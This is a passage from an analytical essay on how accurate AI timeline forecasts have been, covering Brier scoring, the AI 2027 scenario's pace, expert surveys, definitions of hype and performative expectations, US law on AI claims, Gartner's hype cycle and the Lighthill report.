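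Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and these were distributed much like the rest. This suggests that people were still choosing dates the same way as the forecasters who had been wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 usable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

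Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', was based on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data by profession, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put strong AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

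The clustering is some evidence that people pick dates out of habit, though AI Impacts treats the resemblance between old and new predictions as only weak evidence that the newer ones are inaccurate. The paper's explanation of why experts predict badly may be more important. People become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AGI in 20 years gets no such feedback.

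Many current forecasters do get some feedback, because they also predict test scores and company revenue a year or two ahead. This makes the second premise weaker than it was in 2012. These short-term forecasts can now be checked, but a good record on them doesn't make the AGI dates right, since someone can predict next year's test scores well and still misjudge what those scores mean for AGI.

### What a list of failures leaves out

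The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a website that sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 predictions and gives each a 90% chance, about 20 will fail. A list of those 20 would make the forecaster look unreliable, even though the predictions were as accurate as claimed. The archive's entry on Minsky includes the quotation from Life but doesn't mention that he denied it.

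AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is fairer because it also records successes. As of August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and counted one as a success, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and people are more likely to remember an extreme forecast than a sensible one, so this result tells us little about forecasters generally.

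Lists of successes can mislead in the same way. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes acquaintances who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago and were right to, including a co-founder of Anthropic. He admits he thought it was a bad bet at the time. But people who made similar bets on technologies that failed are less likely to appear in an article. A fair test would use forecasts chosen before anyone knew the results.

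### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The rule rewards people for stating what they believe. If an event really has a 30% chance, someone who says 30% will score 0.21 on average, while one who exaggerates and says 90% will score a worse 0.57.

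A forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it arrived, so that one miss shows very little. Ten unrelated 50% forecasts that all failed would be much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would be that unlucky only about once in a thousand times. But when ten people name the same year for AGI, their forecasts are related, because they will all miss if it arrives later. The forecasts of the AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s were also related to some extent, because the pioneers shared many beliefs about how hard the problem was.

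Sceptics can also look better than they are until the event happens. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1% chance every year and another gives it 10%. After 20 years without AGI, their average Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the sceptic looks a hundred times better. If AGI then arrives in the 21st year, the averages become 0.047 and 0.048, so the sceptic's lead over the first 20 years was almost no guide to which of them to believe.

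Nobody can score Simon this way because he gave no probability. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that long-range forecasters on other subjects also rarely stated their confidence, and that their wording was often too vague to judge.

### How closely reality followed AI 2027

AI 2027 didn't give a probability for each event, so in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded it on speed. They calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. Averaging across categories of prediction gave between 0.58 and 0.66, which they summarised as 65%. At that pace, 12 months of the scenario take about 18 months. By July, a preliminary analysis of newer data gave about 75%, at which 12 months of the scenario would take 16.

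The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. For time horizons, the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the timeline model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty curve on the scenario's website.

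Lifland and Kokotajlo have an obvious interest in a good grade. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, and a less sympathetic grader might have been stricter. But they published their spreadsheet, and they averaged over categories, which made them look less accurate. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% using the median.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. That error is much smaller than Simon's or Minsky's, but so far it has been measured only on the early, less dramatic part of the scenario. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

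### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A survey at the end of 2024 collected forecasts from 421 people about what would happen in AI in 2025. Epoch AI graded their answers with AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey.

| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 81% |
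| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, with Cybench the main exception. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion. But revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have forecast too little, at $19.2 billion.

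The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, so the respondents would have done about as well by answering 50% each time. They were less successful here than with test scores, but three questions are far too few to show that they are bad at forecasting risk ratings.

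These respondents were atypical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The organisations behind the grading also have some interest in showing that such people forecast well, since AI Futures Project makes its own forecasts. However, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the survey gives no reason to prefer shorter timelines to longer ones.

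LEAP's experts were much too cautious about coding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of the 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the total. The experts were still wrong by years, but they missed less progress than the percentages suggest.

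The result is more credible because the institute depends on people finding its panels useful, yet published evidence that its own experts had done badly. Its other results are less one-sided. In spring 2026, its experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected about 3.5. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached just over three hours.

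### Who came closest?

In Todd's October 2026 comparison of several groups, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to allow six to 18 months for what leaders promised in six.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts' survey of researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, so his Brier score will be 0.86 if the proof holds. Murphy and colleagues reported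 that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That forecast would score a respectable 0.16, although it would not have led readers to expect a solution in 2026.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". If the proof is right, Marcus was clearly wrong, but a list of broken promises about AI would not include a sceptic's mistake like this one.

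Todd had reason to welcome these results. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and people accused him of believing company hype. He admits mistakes, but he mostly underestimated AI progress, which supports his broader case. For instance, he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

His ranking also seems too neat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from a 2022 contest and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate, although the contest covered several risks besides AI. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

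Many of Todd's questions are also not separate tests, because they depend on the same trend. If AI as a whole improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low. Earlier evidence pointed the other way. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a 2021 review of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting every forecast towards faster progress now assumes that the last 18 months were typical.

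The predictions that AI Forecast Ledger lists as failed include several by company leaders, which seems to contradict Todd's verdict on them. Much of the difference arises because the Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its date, while Todd considers how late it was. For example, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code missed its deadline, but his company came fairly close within about a year. The Ledger's method is better for readers who need to know what will be true on a particular day, while Todd's is more useful for judging how fast AI is moving.

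### Musk's dates and Hinton's radiologists

Elon Musk's predictions look bad under either method. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares two of them. In April 2024, Musk said AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (2025). In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

Marcus says Musk simply pushed the date back two years. The new claim leaves out physical work and doesn't mention being smarter than any human, but it is similar enough to the old one for the complaint to be reasonable. If "probably" meant 75%, the 2024 prediction scores 0.56. That isn't disastrous for a single forecast, but Musk has a longer record of missed dates. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus recalls Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis in 2020.

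Marcus has an interest too, because he is a prominent sceptic and failed predictions of AGI support his position. But he offered to bet Musk a million dollars against each prediction, and Musk didn't reply to either offer.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Those dates don't match Hinton's five years exactly, but demand clearly hadn't collapsed by 2021.

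Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been a serious mistake. But we can't judge from the headcount whether he was right that AI would do better than radiologists. For that, we would need to compare the two on the same work in 2021. Even if AI had been better at reading scans, hospitals might have needed just as many radiologists to do the rest of the job or to read a growing number of scans.

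### Capability against economic effect

The commentator Richard Hanania makes this distinction for AI as a whole. He thinks people who predicted that AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that the economy and daily life have changed so little.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Researchers may improve the underlying methods quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. On their view, even an accurate forecast of test scores is little help in predicting when the economy will change. Simon made a similar distinction between what machines would be able to do and which jobs people would still hold.

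Marcus says the global economy has "scarcely budged" because of AI. Epoch AI cites Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

However, the lack of a large economic effect so far counts against a forecaster only if that forecaster expected one by now. Todd didn't; he wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, as did most of the forecasters he compared. People who think AI will spread slowly expected the same, so we can't use the lack of an effect to judge who is right about 2030. Similarly, a jump in FrontierMath scores doesn't count against someone who never thought such scores mattered much. The two camps are largely scoring different things, and each can point to a good record.

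They disagree about whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can have drastic effects. In AI 2027, a single company uses AI to speed up its own research, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change how they work. Anthropic's rapid shift to having AI write most of its code shows that an AI company can adopt its own tools quickly, but not that faster coding leads to research breakthroughs like those in the story.

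Both camps might accept revenue as a test, because it measures what customers will pay for AI outside the laboratory. Revenue has repeatedly beaten forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. That is still only about 0.1% of world output, so it barely shows up in economic statistics. But if it kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as AI revenue did in 2025, it would reach about $2.3 trillion by mid-2028, or roughly 2% of world output.

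Anyone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did should therefore predict that revenue growth will slow sharply before then. If it doesn't, that will be strong evidence against their view. A slowdown would be weaker evidence for it, since a shortage of chips or competition pushing down prices could also cause one.

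## What hype is and how expectations act

People who distrust a timeline claim often call it hype. In everyday use the word can mean anything from a lie to a loud advertisement, so it is hard to tell what the speaker is accused of. A more useful definition is promotion that raises expectations beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. The speaker must be trying to win something, such as money, customers, recruits or attention.

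### Error, lies, failed forecasts and advertising

An error can mislead readers without promoting anything. For example, a spreadsheet mistake made experts look no better than amateurs at predicting AI, but Armstrong and Sotala weren't using it to sell anything.

Some hype consists of lies, which are statements the speaker believes to be false. But a founder who makes an unsupported sales pitch is hyping even if he sincerely believes it.

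A sincere forecast that proves wrong may have been a good one. If the evidence supports a 70% chance and a forecaster says 70%, the event will still fail to happen three times in ten, and that doesn't make the forecast hype. But a company that promises a breakthrough without any evidence is hyping, even if the breakthrough happens to arrive on time.

Ordinary advertising promotes a product but needn't exaggerate. An advertisement such as "This chatbot costs $20 a month and can summarise documents" may be entirely accurate. Boasts like "the best coffee in the world" exaggerate, but few customers take them literally, so they raise expectations very little. American lawyers call such boasts puffery.

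### Hype as something a crowd produces

Scholars often use "hype" to mean a process involving many people rather than a fault in one person's claim. Bareis's *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being* starts from the communication scholar Powers's 2012 definition of hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" that ends in a crisis of value. Bareis disagrees about the ending because he thinks somebody always profits. He defines hype as staging and circulating an attractive future that has been exaggerated for the promoters' own advantage. The audience also takes part, because a promise spreads only if people repeat it.

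Bareis uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to distinguish hype from lying. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, but Bareis thinks "hypers" say whatever will excite people without caring whether it is true.

To explain the excitement over ChatGPT, he read AI companies' websites, public remarks by 19 prominent figures, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found four recurring themes:

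- Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's page invited users to "Ask me anything!", although the model often made things up.
- Journalists dwelt on the uncanny side of chatbots, as when Microsoft's Bing told a reporter to leave his wife.
- The press described a battle between technology giants.
- Prominent people promised either salvation or catastrophe. (Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts such promises and turns them into dangers is criti-hype.)

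The battle theme supports Bareis's view that hype is a joint product. He found that the Times used the metaphor more than the chief executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him. Critics who blame AI hype entirely on the companies therefore overlook the press's role.

The evidence for the speakers' motives is much weaker. Bareis interpreted public statements, which can't show whether someone privately cared about the truth. His list includes executives who sell AI as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who warn about it, and their quotations alone don't show that all of them were opportunists. He also selected the articles himself from several hundred search results, all from one newspaper, and acknowledges that he didn't examine investment or share prices.

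His definition also requires that the future be exaggerated, which he supports partly by arguing that language models are unsuited to logic. That was a common view in 2024, but AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Many claims about the first ChatGPT were nonetheless exaggerated when people made them. But a critic who calls a promise exaggerated is also making a claim about the technology, which can turn out to be wrong.

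### "Deep hype" and promises without a deadline

Most hype ends when the product arrives and disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hype about AGI can avoid this. He calls it "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so that hardly anyone can check the promise in the present. His explanation has four steps:

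1. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive or how it will make money. Its effects on government, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics are also uncertain.
2. AI leaders fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that appear in essays, technical documents and testimony. Audiences don't recognise them as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers.
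3. The fictions attract venture capital. These investors back companies that make no profit yet in the hope of enormous returns, so they reward large promises. The technology critic Meredith Whittaker made a similar point in 2023, when she said that the venture capital model "needs to be understood as requiring hype", as quoted in Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*.
4. The investment, together with real progress in chatbots, makes the fictions more believable. The remaining uncertainty leaves room for new ones, and the process repeats.

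Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that deep hype lets private companies decide what the future will look like, while regulation comes to seem futile.

His evidence is a selection of statements and events. Hassabis, for example, said that AGI could help cure terrible diseases and let people colonise the galaxy. Sam Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up.

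The quotations show that AI leaders have made grand, vague promises, and the funding shows that investors were willing to pay. But the promises may not be why they paid, since OpenAI also had a very popular product. Belsunces Gonçalves says that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't test this by comparing the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds. He also puts the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May, so his chronology needs checking.

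One of his examples fits the theory badly. He describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon but cites a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Fifteen years later, Legg was still using 2028 and had raised the probability to 65%. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 also fits badly, because outsiders will be able to tell fairly soon whether it failed. The theory works much better for promises with no date, such as colonising the galaxy.

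The theory also depends on AGI being a fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible, but later writes that it counts as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If AGI turns out to be feasible, some of what he calls fiction will have been an early description of a real technology.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

A promise can change what people build, whether or not it is exaggerated. The study of this effect is called the sociology of expectations. Its founding works include Van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), and an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael explain that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when it still needs funding but has not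 been shown to be useful.

Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a laboratory says that a new kind of membrane could purify water cheaply. The promise first attracts allies, such as a funder, a few companies and some students. Van Lente and colleagues, quoted by Nerlich (2017), add that expectations give these allies roles and obligations to one another. Once the funder has budgeted for cheap membranes and the companies have planned products around them, the laboratory has to deliver, and it will probably drop research that doesn't help. Other laboratories may then need a membrane programme to get any funding.

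Van Lente studied this process at three levels. Inside the company AKZO, expectations shaped a project's research agenda and protected it. Across a whole field, researchers and firms gathered around the promise of membrane technology. At the level of Western culture, he examined the promise of technology in general, with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as his example. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, make the related point that promises can make a new technology appear necessary.

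Similarly, after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft put the technology into its search engine, and Google and IBM worked on chatbots of their own. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could have the same effect inside the company. A manager who accepts the target has a reason to assign staff and computing power to it, and projects that don't contribute become harder to justify.

This research doesn't assume that promises are bad, because new technologies need money and cooperation before anyone knows whether they work, and a promise is one way to get them. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, calls promises part of research itself. Promoters can exaggerate, but without any promises, researchers in a field might never find out which ideas were good.

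### Performative expectations

A performative expectation is a belief about the future that helps bring about or prevent what it describes. The standard self-fulfilling example is a bank run, which Biggs (2011) breaks into steps in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. One depositor believes that a bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. Her withdrawal makes a second depositor more likely to believe it, and he withdraws too. Enough withdrawals make the bank fail, though it would have survived if the depositors had believed it was sound.

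Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what happened. The depositors think they noticed the bank was insolvent, when in fact they caused its failure. Performative expectations include cases without this mistake. British drivers, for example, keep left because they expect others to, and they know this is the only reason. Scholars have used "performativity" to mean many things, though, which *Performativity Untangled*, a recent preprint, criticises.

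A self-defeating expectation leads people to act in ways that make it false. Biggs mentions the pursuit of positional goods, which are valuable only if other people lack them. For instance, if many students get a master's degree because they expect it to put them ahead of other applicants, it may no longer do so. A warning about AI would defeat itself if it persuaded companies to take precautions that prevented the disaster. Some critics worry about the opposite effect, that publishing short timelines speeds up the race to build AGI.

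In *How and why theories matter*, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) describe when a theory about society can become self-fulfilling. People must know about the theory and be able to act on it, they must change social and physical arrangements to suit it, and its supporters must have the power to make those changes. The heads of AI companies largely meet these conditions. If they believe that larger models will be more capable, they can build the data centres needed to train them. An independent forecaster can't build data centres, but may influence someone who can.

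Belief alone can't fulfil every expectation. Biggs discusses the fraudster Charles Ponzi, who promised investors a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. He never attempted the trade and instead paid early investors with later investors' money. This made the belief in high returns self-fulfilling for a while, but the scheme created no value and eventually collapsed. Belief in AGI can likewise raise an AI company's share price and pay for its computers, but it can't make the wrong training method work. A rising valuation is therefore evidence that investors believe in AGI, but only weak evidence that AGI is near.

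It is also hard to show that an expectation changed anything. In schools, researchers can tell teachers that randomly chosen pupils have high potential, then compare those pupils' later results with their classmates'. Researchers can't run a similar experiment on a whole society's belief in AGI. AI companies might have built most of the same data centres to serve their existing customers, so anyone who claims that hype caused the investment needs evidence about what would have happened without it.

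### Three hard cases

Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 is promotional, because Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool, but it isn't hype if the count is right. It would become hype if Anthropic used it to suggest that its engineers were five times as productive, since the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure productivity.

Accurate forecasts can also help companies raise money. Suppose an AI company had told investors at the end of 2024 that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would nearly quintuple in 2025. Many outsiders would have called this hype, as the median forecast in AI Digest's survey was only about half of the three companies' actual revenue. But those outsiders would have been wrong if the company's own orders supported the forecast. A company's wish to raise money is a reason to check its forecast,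 but it doesn't make the forecast unsound. "What the evidence supports" has to refer to the evidence the speaker has, though a company that keeps its evidence secret can't expect others to believe its forecast. The forecast might also have been partly performative, if the money it raised paid for the computers and sales staff that produced the revenue.

The hardest case to classify is an honest forecast date with poor support. For example, the AI 2027 website showed a steep curve that the group's timeline model hadn't produced. The graph promoted the scenario and made the forecast look better supported than it was, so it fits the simpler definition of hype fairly well. It doesn't fit Bareis's definition, because the authors don't seem to have been indifferent to the truth. They apologised for the graph and paid the critic who had found the errors. Bareis's definition is mainly about the people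 involved, whereas the simpler one is about the claim and how it is used. The graph would have been just as misleading if the authors had kept it private, but it wouldn't have been hype.

### Where American law draws the line

American law is much stricter on claims about the present than on predictions. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. According to the SEC, Delphia claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that helped choose investments, but it had no such capability. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

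The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and alleged that the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. This standard is close to the definition of hype used here, because it depends on the evidence the company had when it made the claim.

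Companies have more freedom when they make predictions to investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many "forward-looking statements" from private lawsuits. A listed company is generally safe if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The Supreme Court also gave opinions some protection in *Omnicare* (2015), holding that a sincere opinion in a share-registration document isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

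The 1995 Act doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own cases, and it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on it for what it said about recursive self-improvement in its own offering, though the rule about opinions still applied.

An executive who tells an interviewer that AGI will arrive by 2028 runs little legal risk if he believes it, but he runs more if he falsely tells investors that his company's AI already does the work of a research engineer. The absence of lawsuits over a predicted date is therefore almost no evidence that the date is well supported. Readers have good reason to look closely at what a company says its systems can do now, since false claims about that are easier to detect and punish.

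### What would make the charge checkable

The main objection to the word "hype" is that it doesn't distinguish exaggerated claims from sound ones if critics can apply it to any confident claim about the future. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away will regard every prediction for 2028 as exaggerated, so "that's hype" may only mean "I disagree". The theory of deep hype is especially open to this objection. Belsunces Gonçalves treats near dates as a way to create urgency and distant dates as a way to avoid accountability. He also counts both promises and warnings as contributing to hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI leader could say about AGI that would count against the theory.

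Bareis's proposal would make the problem worse. He argues that disputing the plausibility of hypers' claims only gives them more attention, and that critics should instead question whether hypers have the standing to speak. This might deprive some people of an audience they don't deserve, but it gives the public no way to tell a fair accusation from an unfair one, and a company could use the same tactic against its critics.

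The objection defeats careless uses of the word, but it doesn't make the word useless. A critic can make the charge checkable by showing four things:

- what the speaker claimed, including the event, the date and the probability
- what evidence the speaker had at the time, and what probability or date it supported
- what the claim promoted, and to whom
- what evidence would lead the critic to withdraw the charge.

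A critic who also alleges bad faith needs evidence of what the speaker believed, such as a private forecast that gives a much later date than the public one. Better records of old promises would help. *The rise and fall of promises* (Gaillard and Hachana, 2025) proposes a preliminary method for tracing promises in science and uses the blood-testing company Theranos as a recent example of repeated overpromising.

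Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months illustrates the test. Greenblatt took the prediction to imply about a 65% chance of this happening by the deadline, and his own figure would have been about 25%. If the evidence supported 25%, Amodei overstated the chance by about 40 percentage points. But Greenblatt made this comparison after the deadline and without all of Anthropic's internal data, so the charge of hype is plausible but unproven.

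That October, he claimed that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and the case against this claim is stronger. It was about the present, so the company could have counted how much of its merged code Claude was writing. Greenblatt put the share at about half.

Sceptics' claims need the same scrutiny as optimistic ones. When Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy", he implied that its probability was close to zero. His claim wasn't hype, because it lowered expectations, but readers could still ask what evidence supported his confidence.

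## Hype cycles and AI winters

Sceptics sometimes dismiss a new prediction of when AGI will arrive because they think AI moves in cycles, in which expectations peak, collapse and later recover to a more realistic level. If this pattern were reliable, readers could discount today's forecasts just by noticing how excited people are. The case for it rests on a popular business chart and two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

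### Gartner's curve

The chart comes from Gartner, a research and consulting firm that introduced it in the mid-1990s. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and the vertical axis shows expectations, which some older versions called visibility. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* lists five phases:

- **Innovation trigger:** an announcement or demonstration gets people interested.
- **Peak of inflated expectations:** enthusiasm runs ahead of what the technology can do.
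- **Trough of disillusionment:** early projects disappoint and interest falls.
- **Slope of enlightenment:** users work out what the technology is good for.
- **Plateau of productivity:** many organisations adopt it, and expectations match its performance.

According to Gartner (2010), each phase of the hype cycle has its own indicators of market activity, investment and adoption, and analysts use these to judge where a technology belongs on the chart. They assessed 1,800 technologies that year. Gartner recommends the chart to clients who are deciding whether to adopt a technology early or wait.

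The vertical axis of a hype cycle chart has no units, and analysts place technologies on a curve that is already drawn. The chart therefore always shows a peak and a trough, however the technologies have behaved. Most charts also show only a single year, so a proper test of the curve has to follow the same technology for a long time.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace the hype cycle curve to two theories. One describes a burst of excitement that soon fades. The other is the S-curve, on which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Adding the two together produces Gartner's shape only if the timing is right.

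| Year | Excitement | Usefulness, if it comes late | Total | Usefulness, if it comes early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 75 | 115 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 130 | 130 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 140 |

If the technology becomes useful late, the total peaks at 80, drops to 25 and recovers. If it becomes useful early, the total never falls. If it never becomes useful, the total follows the excitement column alone, which collapses permanently. Excitement is the same in every case, so an observer in year 2 can't use it to predict which of these will happen.

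### What the tests found

Steinert and Leifer examined how Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009 treated 46 technologies. For tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it, they also counted news articles to measure visibility and online searches to measure user interest. After comparing these counts with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize" it. They recommended developing a mathematical model of the hype cycle curve so that Gartner could base its placements on numbers.

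In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found results that didn't match Gartner's reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but suggested adding them to existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. Steinert worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

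Detailed counts for three energy technologies can't show what share of all technologies follow the curve. To find out, researchers would need to decide in advance how deep a fall counts as a trough. They would also need to include technologies that vanished, because a sample of today's successes leaves out those that never recovered. CIO Wiki repeats a claim that Gartner predicted the dot-com crash in its 1999 e-business chart. With 1,800 technologies on the charts in a single year, however, some placements will match later events by chance.

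### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

Histories of AI usually place the first AI winter between 1974 and 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that it never happened. Some researchers did lose funding. AI's pioneers had made grand promises and depended on a few government agencies, so they were vulnerable when an agency changed its mind. American funding for machine translation dried up after a damning official report in 1966. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes Hutchins, who wrote about the field's history, as saying that it came to "a virtual end" for over a decade.

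The most famous setback came in Britain. Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, to help him decide which AI projects to fund. *Artificial Intelligence* gave Lighthill's view as a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He submitted the report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

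Lighthill divided AI into industrial automation, computer studies of the brain, and an attempt to bridge the two with a general science of machine intelligence, which included much of the work on robots. He thought automation and brain research had produced real gains, but he was dismissive of the bridging work, where researchers had made their grand promises.

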